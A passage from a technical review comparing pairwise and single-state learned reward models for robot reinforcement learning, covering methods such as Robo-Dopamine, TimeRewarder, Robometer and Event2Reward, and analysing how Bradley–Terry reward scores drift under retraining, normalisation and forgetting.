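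| Progress estimate | Average success |
|---|---|
| All three combined | 85.0% |
| Step-by-step only | 70.0% |
| Start-anchored only | 65.7% |
| Goal-anchored only | 62.5% |

Only the step-by-step estimate compares the robot's current state with a recent one. Its errors accumulate, but it still did better than the two anchored estimates, by 4.3 and 7.5 points. Those gaps are small for a test on only three tasks, and combining the estimates helped more than choosing the best one.

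The method of converting progress into reward mattered even more. When the researchers left out the discount γ and used the plain difference in progress as the reward, the success rate fell to 41.3%, because the robot could gain reward by waiting in a nearly finished state.

### Failure and history in Robo-Dopamine 2.0

In the original Robo-Dopamine, progress can't fall below 0. That scale doesn't suit a robot carrying the wrong object towards a box, which has completed much of the movement but achieved nothing. *Robo-Dopamine 2.0* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to −1. A state 60% of the way through a task still has a progress of 0.6 if it is valid, but −0.6 if the gripper holds the wrong object.

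The hop formula changes to match. When either state is a failure, a backward hop is the loss divided by the distance from the starting value down to −1. Going from a valid state at 0.5 to a failed state at −0.6 loses 1.1 of the available 1.5, so the hop is −0.73. Recovering from −0.6 to 0.6 covers 1.2 of the 1.6 left to the goal, so the hop is +0.75. A failure late in the task has a lower value than the same kind of failure early on. Xu and colleagues chose this scale for training and do not present it as a measured probability of failure.

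Few datasets contain enough failures of the right kind, so the researchers create them with an image-editing model. It changes frames from successful recordings so that the gripper is empty, holds the wrong object or fails to let go. Other edits cover part of the scene or change the background, and these frames keep their original progress value. The reward model therefore has to learn to distinguish failures from irrelevant visual changes.

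Version 2.0 still compares a "before" and an "after" state, but it also receives grids of images from earlier in the attempt, because two images can look the same at different points in a task. Comparing only those two images wouldn't show which point the robot has reached.

Xu and colleagues tested both changes with a real robot that had to fit a block onto pegs four times in a row. After each insertion, the scene looks much as it did after the previous one. Each reward was tested in 20 trials, or 80 insertions:

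| Reward | Successful insertions |
|---|---|
| Reward after each insertion only | 48 of 80 |
| Pairwise reward added | 46 of 80 |
| With failure examples | 50 of 80 |
| With history | 67 of 80 |
| With both | 71 of 80 |

The pairwise reward without history was no better than the simple reward after each insertion, although the simple reward had 300 training episodes and the others had 200. Comparing two images was not enough when the images repeated.

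Failure examples mattered more in three simulated tasks in which a robot placed a cup, placed a container on a plate or handed over a block. The pairwise reward alone led to a 72.2% success rate. Adding history raised this to 75.1%, adding failure examples raised it to 80.6%, and adding both raised it to 86.8%. A reward given only for success led to 85.8%, but took 1,000 rounds of training instead of 300.

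### Time between frames: TimeRewarder

Liu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *TimeRewarder*, use a simpler label that needs no marked sub-tasks. For frames *u* and *v* of a successful video with *T* frames, the model learns to predict the signed time between them as a share of the whole video:

$$d_{uv} = \frac{v - u}{T - 1}$$

In a 101-frame video, the distance from frame 21 to frame 51 is +0.3, and the distance in the reverse direction is −0.3. During policy training, the model predicts the distance from each observation to the next, and that prediction is the reward.

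TimeRewarder's distance label adds no information beyond what single-frame labels contain. Subtracting two of ReWiND's elapsed-time labels gives almost exactly the same distance, and pauses and mistakes in a demonstration distort both kinds of label. Any advantage for TimeRewarder has to come from comparing the frames directly or from how it is trained.

The difference between neighbouring frames in a 101-frame video is only 0.01, so Liu and colleagues sample short gaps more often, choosing each gap with a probability inversely proportional to its length. In this video, neighbouring frames would make up about 19% of the training pairs, and frames 50 apart about 0.4%. VLM-AR3L does not sample nearby moments more often. When Liu and colleagues gave all gaps equal weight, success fell on two tasks that need precise movements, pushing a kettle with a stick and opening a window.

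Reversed pairs supply the negative examples. Without them, success dropped sharply on tasks where the robot often fails to grasp an object, because the model counted failed grasps as partial progress. Training on reversed videos also seems to help with some failures that aren't simple reversals. In one attempt, the robot made the motions of opening a window without touching the handle. Several other reward models responded to the familiar movement, but TimeRewarder's progress estimate rose only when the robot made meaningful contact.

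The main policy test used ten simulated robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, a standard collection that includes opening a door and putting a ball in a basket. The reward model learned each task from 100 successful videos and then stayed frozen while the policy trained for 200,000 steps. Liu and colleagues repeated every experiment with eight random starting points. TimeRewarder had the highest final success rate and learned fastest on nine of the ten tasks, and its success was nearly perfect on nine. It also beat Meta-World's hand-written reward on nine tasks, possibly because that reward gives little guidance before the robot touches the object.

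The policy also received a large bonus for success, about ten times the largest reward the model had given in the first 100 attempts. For runs without this bonus, Liu and colleagues report partial completion of tasks but no full successes. The learned reward guided the robot towards the goal, but the robot appears to have needed the bonus to finish the task within the practice time.

Liu and colleagues also trained a version that scored one frame at a time and used the difference between successive scores as the reward. It did worse than the pairwise version. But the single-frame version also trained on uniformly sampled frames, so it lacked the emphasis on small changes, and it had no reversed pairs. The result therefore supports TimeRewarder's training method as a whole, and is weaker evidence for giving the model two images.

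### How much of a change the reward keeps

The three models would return different values for the same transition, even if all of them were perfectly accurate. In the table below, progress is assumed to rise evenly with time:

| Change in progress | VLM-AR3L reward | Robo-Dopamine hop | TimeRewarder distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 to 0.70 | +1 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 0.70 to 0.40 | −1 | −0.43 | −0.30 |
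| 0.90 to 0.95 | +1 | +0.50 | +0.05 |
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

VLM-AR3L keeps only the direction of change, so it can't distinguish a large advance from a small one. Robo-Dopamine's hop is +0.50 for both a large step in the middle of a task and a small step near the end, if each covers half of what remains. Converting the hop back into a distance requires the earlier progress value. TimeRewarder's distances can be added together, but they measure how long a demonstrator would take, which may not reflect difficulty much. For example, lifting a ball takes only a moment but can determine whether the whole attempt succeeds.

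Keeping more detail also weakens the original argument for pairs. A model can often detect that a cow has come closer without any information about what happens after the agent reaches it. To return a hop of +0.5, it has to estimate how much of the task remains, which is why Robo-Dopamine receives an image of the goal. TimeRewarder has to learn how long the whole task usually takes. Only a model that returns direction alone can work without information about the whole task, and it can't reward the agent more for filling the bucket than for taking another step towards the cow.

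## The case for using both, or for subtracting single-state scores

A single-state score can indicate how far along a task the agent is, which a pairwise reward that gives only the direction of change does not. In a milking task, for example, a full bucket scores higher than a cow in the distance. Some researchers therefore use both, either by adding the two rewards together or by training one model on both signals. Others learn one score per state and reward the agent for the change in it.

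### Adding the two rewards: VLM-AR3L

In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues train a single-state model and a pairwise model side by side and add their outputs:

$$R_t = \alpha\,R^{\text{abs}}(s_t) + (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{rel}}(s_t, s_{t-16})$$

They set α to 0.5 in every task and scale both rewards to the same range. Both models learn from the same comparison labels, so the second model needs no extra VLM queries.

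The single-state score shows where the agent is, and the pairwise reward shows which way it has moved. Suppose both run from −1 to 1, with these made-up scores for the cow task:

| Situation | Single-state score | Pairwise reward | Combined reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking towards a distant cow | −0.4 | +1 | 0.30 |
| Standing still in front of a cow | 0.6 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Backing away from a nearby cow | 0.4 | −1 | −0.30 |
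| Filling the bucket | 0.9 | +1 | 0.95 |

Adding the pairwise reward to the single-state score works better than using either alone. The pairwise reward can't distinguish filling the bucket from walking towards a distant cow. The single-state score is higher for standing still in front of a cow than for walking towards one, although only the walk is progress.

The formula still rewards the agent at every step for staying where it is. If filling the bucket ends the episode, an agent with 400 steps left and a discount of 0.99 could collect a discounted reward of about 29 by waiting, compared with 0.95 for finishing. The agents that Chen and colleagues trained did learn to milk cows, but the formula doesn't rule this problem out.

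The sum also passes on half of any drift in the single-state score. If retraining lowers the score for standing in front of a cow from 0.6 to 0, the combined reward falls from 0.3 to 0, even if the pairwise model hasn't changed. Equal weights also don't guarantee equal influence. If most single-state scores in an episode lie between −0.1 and 0.1 while the pairwise reward jumps between −1 and +1, the pairwise model determines almost all of the variation in the reward.

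Chen and colleagues compared the sum with each reward alone and found it best or close to best in most tasks. The single-state score helped most in tasks with a clear overall measure of progress, and the pairwise reward helped most in long or visually ambiguous ones. Performance suffered only when α was very small or very large. The sum can't correct a mistake that both models learned from the same labels. If the VLM confuses sheep with cows, both models will reward the agent for approaching a sheep.

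### Two training signals for one score: Robometer

*ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) instead combines the two kinds of judgement during training. Its reward model, Robometer, learns from more than a million recordings that cover 21 types of robot and include many failed attempts. Elapsed-time labels don't work for failures. If a robot drops a cup halfway to the shelf, it is hard to decide whether its progress is 0.1 or 0.4, but easy to see that it did worse than a robot that got the cup onto the shelf.

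The researchers start from a 4-billion-parameter VLM and add up three losses with equal weight:

- The *progress loss* trains the model to predict elapsed time, from 0 to 1, at each frame of a successful demonstration. This sets the scale.
- The *preference loss* trains it to predict which of two whole videos better completes the written task. This orders attempts of different quality, including failures that have no progress labels.
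- The *success loss* trains it to predict at each frame whether the task is finished, which lets a robot end an episode without a person watching.

People don't have to judge most of the pairs to produce the preference labels. The program pairs a success with a failure at the same task, a video of the right task with a video of a different one, or a normal video with a partly rewound copy. Both videos in a pair have eight frames, so the model can't use length as a sign of quality.

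Preferences also make some recordings usable that would otherwise be hard to label. The extended version of *Robometer* (2026) uses one collection of about 108,000 recordings only for preferences. The operators had stopped recording at very different times after finishing the task, so elapsed time was a poor label for progress.

When Robometer rewards an agent, it receives one video and returns the progress at the current moment, so it is a single-state model in the sense used here. The comparisons affect the reward only by changing the network that produces the score.

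To measure what each signal contributes, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained versions of the model on 1,709 successful demonstrations from LIBERO, a collection of simulated robot tasks. They then added 1,929 failed attempts. They tested all versions on LIBERO tasks that they had kept out of training:

| Training | Match with time in successful videos | Agreement with the true ranking of attempts | Final score of successes minus failures |
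|---|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.11 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.22 |
| Failed attempts added | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

Preferences improved the ranking even before the model was trained on any real failures, though they somewhat weakened the match with time. Adding failed attempts then brought the largest gain. On real robots in unfamiliar scenes, agreement with the true ranking rose in the same order, from 0.31 to 0.54 to 0.64. Leaving out the success loss mattered less, lowering the simulated ranking score from 0.92 to 0.89.

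The better scores also helped policies learn faster on two of the held-out tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies learned faster with the full model than with either reduced version, and two to four times faster than with a reward given only for success.

On a real robot, the researchers used the score itself as the reward, rather than the change in score. The robot had to lift a bowl out of a dish rack and put it on the table. At every step before success, its reward was its estimated progress minus 1. Waiting at a progress of 0.9 gave a reward of −0.1 per step, and only finishing gave a positive reward. This removes the incentive to linger that remains in VLM-AR3L's sum. Success rose from 20% to 85% in about 45 minutes of training, compared with 55% for RoboReward, a model that scores progress from 1 to 5. RoboReward often gave the top score when the robot moved the wrong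 object.

### Rewarding the change in a score: Event2Reward

The other way to remove the incentive to linger is to pay the agent only for changes in its score. Nie, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Event2Reward*, do this with potential-based shaping. Robo-Dopamine uses the same formula, but its progress estimate comes partly from comparing successive states. Event2Reward estimates progress separately at each moment and then subtracts:

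$$r_t = r_t^{\text{env}} + \gamma\,p_{t+1} - p_t$$

Here *r*ᵉⁿᵛ is the task's own reward and *p* is the estimated progress, between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, going from 0.40 to 0.45 changes the reward by about +0.05, falling from 0.60 to 0.40 changes it by about −0.20, and waiting at 0.90 changes it by −0.009 per step.

Unlike the outputs of a pairwise model, these differences do not accumulate errors. Suppose the score is 0.1 too high at one moment. The reward for reaching that moment is then about 0.1 too high, and the reward for leaving it is 0.1 too low, so the discounted total is unaffected. Over a whole episode of *T* steps, everything between the first score and the last cancels:

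$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\,(\gamma\,p_{t+1} - p_t) = \gamma^T p_T - p_0$$

Nie and colleagues set the progress of a state that ends the episode to 0, which leaves only −*p*₀. The agent can't change that number by choosing a different route. The learned reward therefore affects how early the agent gets feedback, but not which policy is best. This holds only if the function that computes *p* stays fixed, and they freeze it before the policy starts to learn.

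#### Learning from drops and recoveries

Subtraction relies heavily on the score being accurate when something goes wrong. If a robot drops a cup and the score keeps rising, the drop earns a positive reward. Training the score on preferences between whole videos doesn't reliably fix this, because those preferences don't show when progress was lost. A robot can drop the cup and recover during a successful attempt, or make real progress during one that fails.

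Nie and colleagues therefore compare moments within the same attempt. They mark four kinds of event: a stall, a loss of progress that the robot later recovers, a loss that it never recovers, and a point after which it makes no further progress. An annotator marks only the relevant times, such as the last moment before the drop and the moment when the robot has lifted the cup again, and doesn't have to decide how much progress the robot had made at any moment.

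For a drop followed by a recovery, let *p*ₐ be the score just before the drop and *p*ᵣ the score after the recovery. Each frame in between, with score *p*ₜ, adds the loss

$$\ell_t = \big[\,p_t - \min(p_a, p_r) + m\,\big]_+^2$$

where the brackets with a plus sign turn negative values into 0. The margin *m* is normally 0.1. If *p*ₐ is 0.60 and *p*ᵣ is 0.58, every frame with the cup on the table should score at most 0.48. A frame that scores 0.55 adds a loss of 0.07² = 0.0049, and a frame at 0.40 adds nothing. The training step moves only the score of the frame in between and treats *p*ₐ and *p*ᵣ as fixed, so the model can't reduce the loss by simply raising the scores on either side.

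The other events have similar rules. During a stall, the score may vary by 0.02 without penalty. After a loss that the robot never recovers from, the score should stay at least 0.1 below its earlier level. Once the robot stops making progress for good, the score should not rise above its level at that point. Ordinary successful attempts keep their elapsed-time labels, which set the scale.

The researchers started from about 99,000 real-robot recordings and kept 72,592. A VLM annotated the events, people annotated them again without seeing its answers, and a third reviewer settled conflicts. Nie and colleagues give figures for only one collection, in which the VLM and the people agreed on the main type of event in 88% of recordings. Adapting the finished model to a new real-robot task took ten recordings and about one minute of annotation.

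#### What the event comparisons contribute

Nie and colleagues trained several versions of a reward model from the same checkpoint, each with different labels. They used each version to train policies on four long LIBERO tasks, with five runs per task. Average success over the whole of policy training was 19.6% with elapsed-time labels alone and 36.7% with event comparisons added. With the same mix of videos but the event loss switched off, success was 19.1%, so the gain came from the comparisons and not from the extra footage.

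Training on event comparisons without elapsed-time labels also did worse than training on both on all four tasks. In a separate test, the version without the labels satisfied the most event comparisons, 59% against 54% for the combined version, so it had learned something about the order of moments. But its scores varied by only 0.002 within an attempt, compared with 0.51 for the combined version, and subtracting two nearly equal scores leaves the agent with almost no reward.

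Preferences between whole attempts added nothing in this test, with a result of 19.4%, even though the model had learned to tell successes from failures accurately. This need not contradict Robometer's ablation, because Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues mostly tested whether an attempt's final score was at the right level, while Nie and colleagues needed the score to fall at the right moment. A preference for a success over a failure can lower the failure's final score without teaching the model when the score should fall. Qin and colleagues' test of mistakes in demonstrations is consistent with this, since Robometer rarely scored the moments before a mistake above the moment of correction.

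#### Results for policies

The main simulated test covered 40 LIBERO tasks in four groups of ten, again with five runs per task. All policies started from the same pretrained robot controller and learned small corrections to its actions. Average success was 62.5% with Event2Reward, 48.0% with Robometer, 47.5% with Robo-Dopamine and 44.4% with only the task's own reward. Event2Reward had the highest success rate in every group.

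On real robots, each policy had 30 minutes to learn:

| Reward | Three precise insertion tasks | Three object-handling tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 23.3% | 66.7% |
| Robometer | 37.8% | 81.7% |
| Event2Reward | 60.0% | 90.0% |

These results are good evidence for subtracting well-trained scores, but they don't show that subtraction beats a pairwise model. In the LIBERO test, Event2Reward and Robometer each adapted to the tasks with an average of 20 attempts per task, while Robo-Dopamine had one demonstration per task, as its standard procedure specifies. The models also differ in their pretraining data and network size.

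### Learning differences in the critic: Relative Value Learning

*Relative Value Learning* (Höftmann, Robine and Harmeling, 2026) uses the idea of differences to replace the critic, the part of the learning system that predicts future reward but does not supply it. The experiments use points in Atari video games as the reward, with no reward model.

An ordinary critic learns a value *V*(*s*) for each state. As with Bradley–Terry scores, only the differences matter, because the policy needs to know whether an action led somewhere better or worse than expected. Höftmann and colleagues therefore train the critic to predict the difference directly:

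$$\Delta(s_i, s_j) = V(s_i) - V(s_j)$$

They require that swapping the states flips the sign, so Δ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ) = −Δ(*s*ⱼ, *s*ᵢ). If one state is worth 3 more than another, the second must be worth 3 less, and every state must differ from itself by 0. VLM-AR3L's pairwise network doesn't guarantee this.

Training takes two separate steps of play, one from *s*ᵢ to *s*ᵢ′ with reward *r*ᵢ and one from *s*ⱼ to *s*ⱼ′ with reward *r*ⱼ. The critic's estimate moves towards the target

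$$\Delta(s_i, s_j) \leftarrow r_i - r_j + \gamma\,\Delta(s_i', s_j')$$

Suppose the agent scores 1 point after *s*ᵢ and none after *s*ⱼ, and the critic currently estimates that *s*ᵢ′ is worth 2 more than *s*ⱼ′. With γ = 0.99, the new target is 1 − 0 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.98.

If the game ends at *s*ᵢ′, that state is worth 0, so the target depends on the value of *s*ⱼ′ alone, which the critic doesn't estimate. But only one reward remains to be collected from *s*ᵢ, so *V*(*s*ᵢ) equals *r*ᵢ. The researchers can therefore replace Δ(*s*ᵢ′, *s*ⱼ′) with Δ(*s*ᵢ, *s*ⱼ′) − *r*ᵢ, which contains only known quantities.

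They prove that this update is a *contraction*, meaning that applying it to all pairs at once multiplies the largest error by at most γ. With γ = 0.99, at most 37% of the original error remains after 100 updates. Repeating the update therefore converges to the true differences in value. The theorem assumes exact averages over what could happen next and a fixed policy. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network will converge on limited samples while the policy is changing.

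Even a relative critic can benefit from a common scale, because differences alone don't determine how episodes compare with one another. Höftmann and colleagues first set the value at the start of every stretch of play to zero, which leaves the policy's average update correct but makes individual updates noisier. They then compared all the starting states and gave each one an offset based on its average advantage over the rest. In most of the games they examined, the policy needed these offsets to learn well.

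In experiments on 49 Atari games, with ten runs of each, the learning algorithm PPO scored higher with the new critic than with its usual one on 30 games. Learning differences is clearly workable, but it doesn't improve results in every game. The average score rose from about 37,400 to 138,600 in Video Pinball and fell from about 4,400 to 1,200 in Centipede.

The design of the network matters for what these results say about pairwise models. It encodes each state as a list of numbers *f*(*s*), subtracts one list from the other and multiplies the result by a list of learned weights *w*:

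$$\Delta(s_i, s_j) = w \cdot \big(f(s_i) - f(s_j)\big) = w \cdot f(s_i) - w \cdot f(s_j)$$

The critic learns from differences, but its output, the right-hand side, is still one single-state score minus another. The researchers also tried more flexible ways of turning the difference between the two lists into a number, but saw no further improvement.

### What a separate pairwise network could add

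Subtracting one state's score from another's already gives a relative reward, so a second network that compares states needs some other justification. Subtraction takes less compute, and the differences are always consistent. If state B scores 0.2 more than A, and C scores 0.3 more than B, then C must score 0.5 more than A. An agent that goes from A to C and back gains no net reward, apart from the small effect of discounting.

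A pairwise network has to learn this consistency, and may fail to. Suppose it outputs +1 when the agent turns towards a cow, but 0 when the agent turns away, because that prediction is uncertain. The agent can then collect reward by turning back and forth. Subtracting single-state scores also removes one source of drift, because it cancels any update that raises every score by the same amount, again apart from discounting.

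The best argument for the pairwise network is that it may measure small changes more accurately. If a single-state model's errors on two images are independent and typically about 0.05, the error in the difference is about 0.07. Real progress between neighbouring frames of a 101-frame video may be only 0.01, a seventh of that error. A network that receives both images can detect what changed directly, such as a gap closing between a gripper and a handle. This advantage is smaller if the single-state model's errors are correlated. Neighbouring images look alike, so the model may make nearly the same error on both, and subtraction would remove most of it.

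Robometer provides some evidence that processing both videos in a comparison together helps. The standard model does this, so it can relate details in one video to details in the other. A variant with the usual Bradley–Terry loss scored each video separately, and only the loss connected the two scores. In the extended version of the *Robometer* paper, agreement with the true ranking of attempts was 0.64 for joint processing and 0.33 for separate scoring.

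But those rankings came from the progress scores, which the model computes from one video at a time. Joint comparison improved the single-state score but did not replace it. A designer could take this as a reason to compare pairs during training and still subtract scores when rewarding the agent.

Chen and colleagues tested the alternative more directly, and their pairwise network trained better policies than differences between their single-state scores did. They attribute this to noise in the scores. But their single-state model learned only from comparisons, without the progress labels that gave Event2Reward its scale, so better scores might have narrowed the gap.

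On some tasks, no set of single-state scores would be right, so better training can't help. If the agent must keep going round a loop, every step forward is progress, but each lap ends where it began. The differences between single-state scores therefore add up to about zero over a lap, while a pairwise network can reward every step.

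## Do the scores of familiar states really move?

The difference between two single-state scores gives a steady reward only if retraining doesn't change it. In *VLM-AR3L*, Chen and colleagues attribute drift in single-state scores to shifts in normalisation and value scaling. The Bradley–Terry loss allows such shifts, but it also allows other kinds of drift that this explanation leaves out. Some kinds of drift change every score by the same amount, so subtraction cancels them. Others also change the differences between scores, and forgetting can reverse which of two states scores higher.

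### The zero point is free

The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the differences between scores, so retraining can add the same amount to every score without changing the loss. Statisticians usually prevent this shift by requiring all the scores to add up to zero or by setting one item's score to zero, according to *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026). The first method suits a fixed list of tennis players better than an agent that keeps producing new images, because each new batch would move the zero point. The second would work for a reward model, because subtracting the score of one reference image, such as the agent's first view of the meadow, from every score would keep the zero point fixed.

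Both remedies also require a chain of comparisons linking every item to every other. If the judge has never compared riverbank images with meadow images, directly or through other images, all the riverbank scores can rise together without affecting the loss. VLM-AR3L's 50 pairs per 1,000 steps contain at most 100 images, so at least nine images in ten never get a label, and the network has to score them by their resemblance to labelled ones.

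The zero point is free to move, but it doesn't have to. Each training step on a pair pushes one score up as hard as it pushes the other down. If the reward model were a table with a separate entry for each image, the sum of the entries would never change. But a neural network uses the same weights for all images. Raising the score of one close-up of a cow also raises the scores of similar close-ups, so the average over a fixed set of images can drift. The loss doesn't cause this drift directly, but it doesn't correct it either.

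### The scale can keep growing

For a pair that the model orders correctly, the loss is 0.31 when the two scores differ by 1, 0.13 when they differ by 2 and 0.02 when they differ by 4. If the scores agree with every label, each doubling of all the scores lowers the loss further.

In the simplest case, plain gradient descent on a single pair, the gap grows roughly with the logarithm of training time. Once the gap is large, each doubling of training time adds about 0.69 to it. A later version of the reward model can therefore have wider gaps than an earlier one without having learned anything new about cows.

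Conflicting labels can stop this growth. Fang and colleagues cite Ford's 1957 proof that the best-fitting scores are finite only if, however the items are split into two groups, each group contains an item that has beaten one from the other. A full milk bucket can easily break this condition. If the VLM ranks it higher in every comparison, any finite score could be raised to fit the labels better.

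VLM errors create some conflicting labels. The program rarely queries the same pair of images twice, so the conflict would more often be a cycle, in which the VLM ranks A above B, B above C and C above A. No set of single-state scores can fit all three labels, which limits the gaps between these states' scores. A pairwise network can fit all three, so the growth of its outputs is even less limited. VLM-AR3L's rounding hides most of this growth.

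Labels that record the strength of a preference don't fix the scale either. In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) train reward models for language models on grades such as "slightly better" and "significantly better", with learned thresholds that divide the score differences into grades. They prove that, without regularisation, the training problem has unbounded solutions whenever some set of scores and thresholds puts every example in the right grade. Doubling all the scores and thresholds keeps every example in its grade and raises the probability the model assigns to that grade.

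*Regularisation* adds a penalty to the loss for large values. If the penalty for one pair is λ/2 times the square of the gap, the best gap is about 3.4 with λ = 0.01 and about 1.6 with λ = 0.1. The penalty makes the scale finite, but the unit then depends on a training setting rather than on the task.

*Controllable AI* (2026), a study of steerable generative models, describes a similar drift in the scale of a network's internal representation. A quantity that the training objective doesn't correct moves in whatever direction lowers the loss fastest, and an explicit anchor can limit the drift.

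### Output limits squeeze the old scores

Output limits like RL-VLM-F's stop this growth, but a better new state can then push the old scores down. If a network spaces *n* states evenly between −1 and 1, neighbouring states are

$$\frac{2}{n-1}$$

apart. With five states the gap is 0.5, and the scores are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. If the agent then reaches a sixth state that is better than all of these, the gap shrinks to 0.4. The old scores become −1, −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, so the state that used to score 1 has lost 0.4 without getting any worse.

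Even spacing is a simplification. With four states, equally frequent comparisons and no conflicting labels, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest when the scores are near −1, −0.6, 0.6 and 1. But the lowest and highest scores can never be more than 2 apart, so new states still leave less room for the old ones.

How much the scores get squeezed in VLM-AR3L depends on the task. Chen and colleagues list a final tanh function, which keeps scores within the limits, for the network they use in pole balancing and the robot-arm tasks, but not for the larger network that scores images in the rope, water and Minecraft tasks. They do scale the single-state and pairwise rewards to the same bounded range before adding them, so the Minecraft scores could get squeezed at that point instead.

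The pairwise design has an advantage here because it gives each pair of states its own probability. Learning that a full bucket beats a nearby cow therefore doesn't reduce the range available for judging that a nearby cow beats a distant one.

### Normalisation can change a score without changing the model

The table shows how the scores of four familiar states, normalised to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, change when a fifth, much better state is added. The raw scores of the first four stay the same.

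| State | Raw score | Normalised over four states | Normalised over five states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty meadow | 0 | −1.34 | −0.90 |
| Distant cow | 1 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Nearby cow | 2 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Cow within reach | 3 | 1.34 | −0.06 |
| Full bucket | 10 | – | 1.92 |

The new state raises the mean from 1.5 to 3.2 and the standard deviation from 1.12 to 3.54. The rewards for the nearby cow and the cow within reach both change from positive to negative. The gap between neighbouring states among the original four falls from 0.89 to 0.28, so even a reward based on differences would shrink by more than two thirds.

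A single image would hardly affect statistics taken over 100,000 images, but a change in the agent's behaviour could. Suppose that at first 90% of the images show meadow, with a raw score of 0, and 10% show a cow, with a raw score of 1. A cow image then has a normalised score of 3.0. Once the agent has learned to find cows and half its images show one, the same image scores 1.0, even though no new kind of state has appeared and the reward model may not have changed.

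Another problem with rescaling each episode by its own lowest and highest scores is that neither is known until the episode ends. In *TOPReward*, Chen and colleagues therefore rescale only finished episodes.

Rescaling with the lowest and highest scores so far would not solve the problem. Suppose the raw score rises from −5 to −3. The latest moment is then rescaled to 1, as if the task were finished. If the raw score later reaches −1, that same moment drops to 0.5. Rescaling each episode separately also makes episodes hard to compare, because the best moments of failed and successful attempts all get a score of 1.

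### Differences and signs

Shift, scale, squeezing and normalisation all preserve the order of the states, as long as the model still fits the old labels and the scale stays positive. They differ in what they do to the size of a difference:

| Source of drift | One state's score | Difference between two scores | Sign of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift of the zero point | changes | stays the same | stays the same |
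| Growing scale | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Squeezing by output limits | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Normalisation with new statistics | changes | changes | stays the same |
| Forgetting | can change | can change | can change |

In the cow example, subtraction removes the shift caused by normalisation but not the change of scale. The reward for moving from the distant cow to the nearby one falls from 0.89 before the bucket arrives to 0.28 afterwards, but it stays positive.

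Four of these sources of drift therefore do not affect a reward that keeps only the sign, whether the sign comes from a pairwise network or from subtracting two single-state scores. Much of the stability that Chen and colleagues attribute to comparing pairs could come from reducing each comparison to +1, 0 or −1.

The sign must still be clear enough to detect. VLM-AR3L's threshold of 0.52 corresponds to a gap of 0.08 between two Bradley–Terry scores. If scores range from −1 to 1, 26 evenly spaced states are 0.08 apart, and with more states a move to the next one would earn nothing. VLM-AR3L compares images 16 steps apart, which would help by making the typical gap larger.

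### Forgetting can reverse the order

Training a neural network on new labels changes weights that also affect its outputs for old images. If training doesn't include enough of the old labels to correct this, the network can start to misjudge images it used to judge correctly.

*FLoRA* (Marta, Holk and colleagues, 2025) shows this happening in reward models for robots. In one simulated task, the researchers trained a reward model on up to 5,000 comparisons to reward a robot arm for closing a drawer, then continued training it on 200 new comparisons that favoured closing the drawer from the right. Afterwards, the model gave high rewards only in a narrow region of the situations and actions they sampled. A policy trained on this model learned to avoid the left side but could end up pushing the table instead of the drawer. The researchers call this *catastrophic reward forgetting*.

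Their remedy, FLoRA, freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to each hidden layer. The correction is the product of two narrow matrices, one of which starts at zero, so the reward is unchanged when the new training begins. For a layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs, they train 8,192 numbers instead of 65,536, which makes the model less likely to overfit the new comparisons.

The benefit was clearest in a button-pressing task with 200 new comparisons. With FLoRA, policies averaged 1,044 on the original task's reward, versus 210 with ordinary retraining. Mixing the old comparisons into the new training worked almost as well, scoring 1,035.

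Marta and colleagues also used the *EPIC distance* to measure how far each drawer model had moved from the original. This measure ignores changes that can't affect which policy is best, such as multiplying all rewards by the same positive number. The distance was 0.216 for FLoRA, 0.311 for retraining with the old comparisons included, and 0.327 for ordinary retraining. A change of scale can't explain these distances. Keeping the old comparisons did much less to preserve the drawer model than the button results might suggest.

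This is good evidence that forgetting happens in single-state reward models, but the test was harsher than retraining in the cow task. The test's new comparisons expressed an additional preference, while the goal of milking a cow never changes. The training loop for the cow task also keeps the old labels. Forgetting should therefore be milder in the cow task, though the drawer result suggests it may still occur.

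Pairwise models can forget too. VLM-AR3L's pairwise network passes every image through the same encoder, which new labels can change. Suppose a batch of images of full buckets makes the encoder less sensitive to the size of a distant cow. The network may then output 0 for an approach to the cow that used to get +1. Marta and colleagues tested only models that score each state and action separately, so their results don't show whether pairwise models forget more or less.

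### What VLM-AR3L measured

Chen and colleagues support their claim about stability with one figure. They scored one expert demonstration with the reward models saved after 512,000 and 942,000 training steps. Along the demonstration, they plotted the single-state model's scores and the running total of the pairwise model's rewards. The single-state curves differed substantially between the two checkpoints, while the pairwise curves were more alike.

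Both models learned from the same comparison labels, so the labels alone can't explain the contrast. At the sampling rate that Chen and colleagues list, the models would have had 25,600 comparisons by the first checkpoint and 47,100 by the second. Nearly half of the labels at the second checkpoint would have been new, so the interval between the two is a reasonable place to look for drift.

But the models differ in several ways. One takes a single image and returns a score on a scale with no fixed zero, while the other takes two images and has its output rounded to +1, 0 or −1. The figure also compares scores with a running total. A shift or change of scale alone would separate the single-state curves, even if the model still ranked every moment in the same order. Chen and colleagues blame normalisation and value scaling, but they don't test these separately from the other possible causes.

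Summing can also hide changes in the pairwise reward. If 20 transitions go from 0 to +1 between checkpoints and 20 nearby ones go from +1 to 0, the totals end up equal although 40 rewards have changed. But summing doesn't always make the pairwise model look more stable. If the model lost a +1 at every tenth step, the two curves would move steadily apart.

The choice of an expert demonstration also matters. Because an expert makes progress most of the time, a model that returned +1 for every transition would produce two identical rising lines. It would look stable even though it couldn't detect a setback.

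The figure shows that the single-state scores of one familiar sequence moved during training, but it is weak evidence that comparing two images kept the other reward steady. Policies trained on differences between single-state scores performed worse, but that doesn't settle the question either, because the test didn't measure how much those differences changed between checkpoints.

### A fairer test

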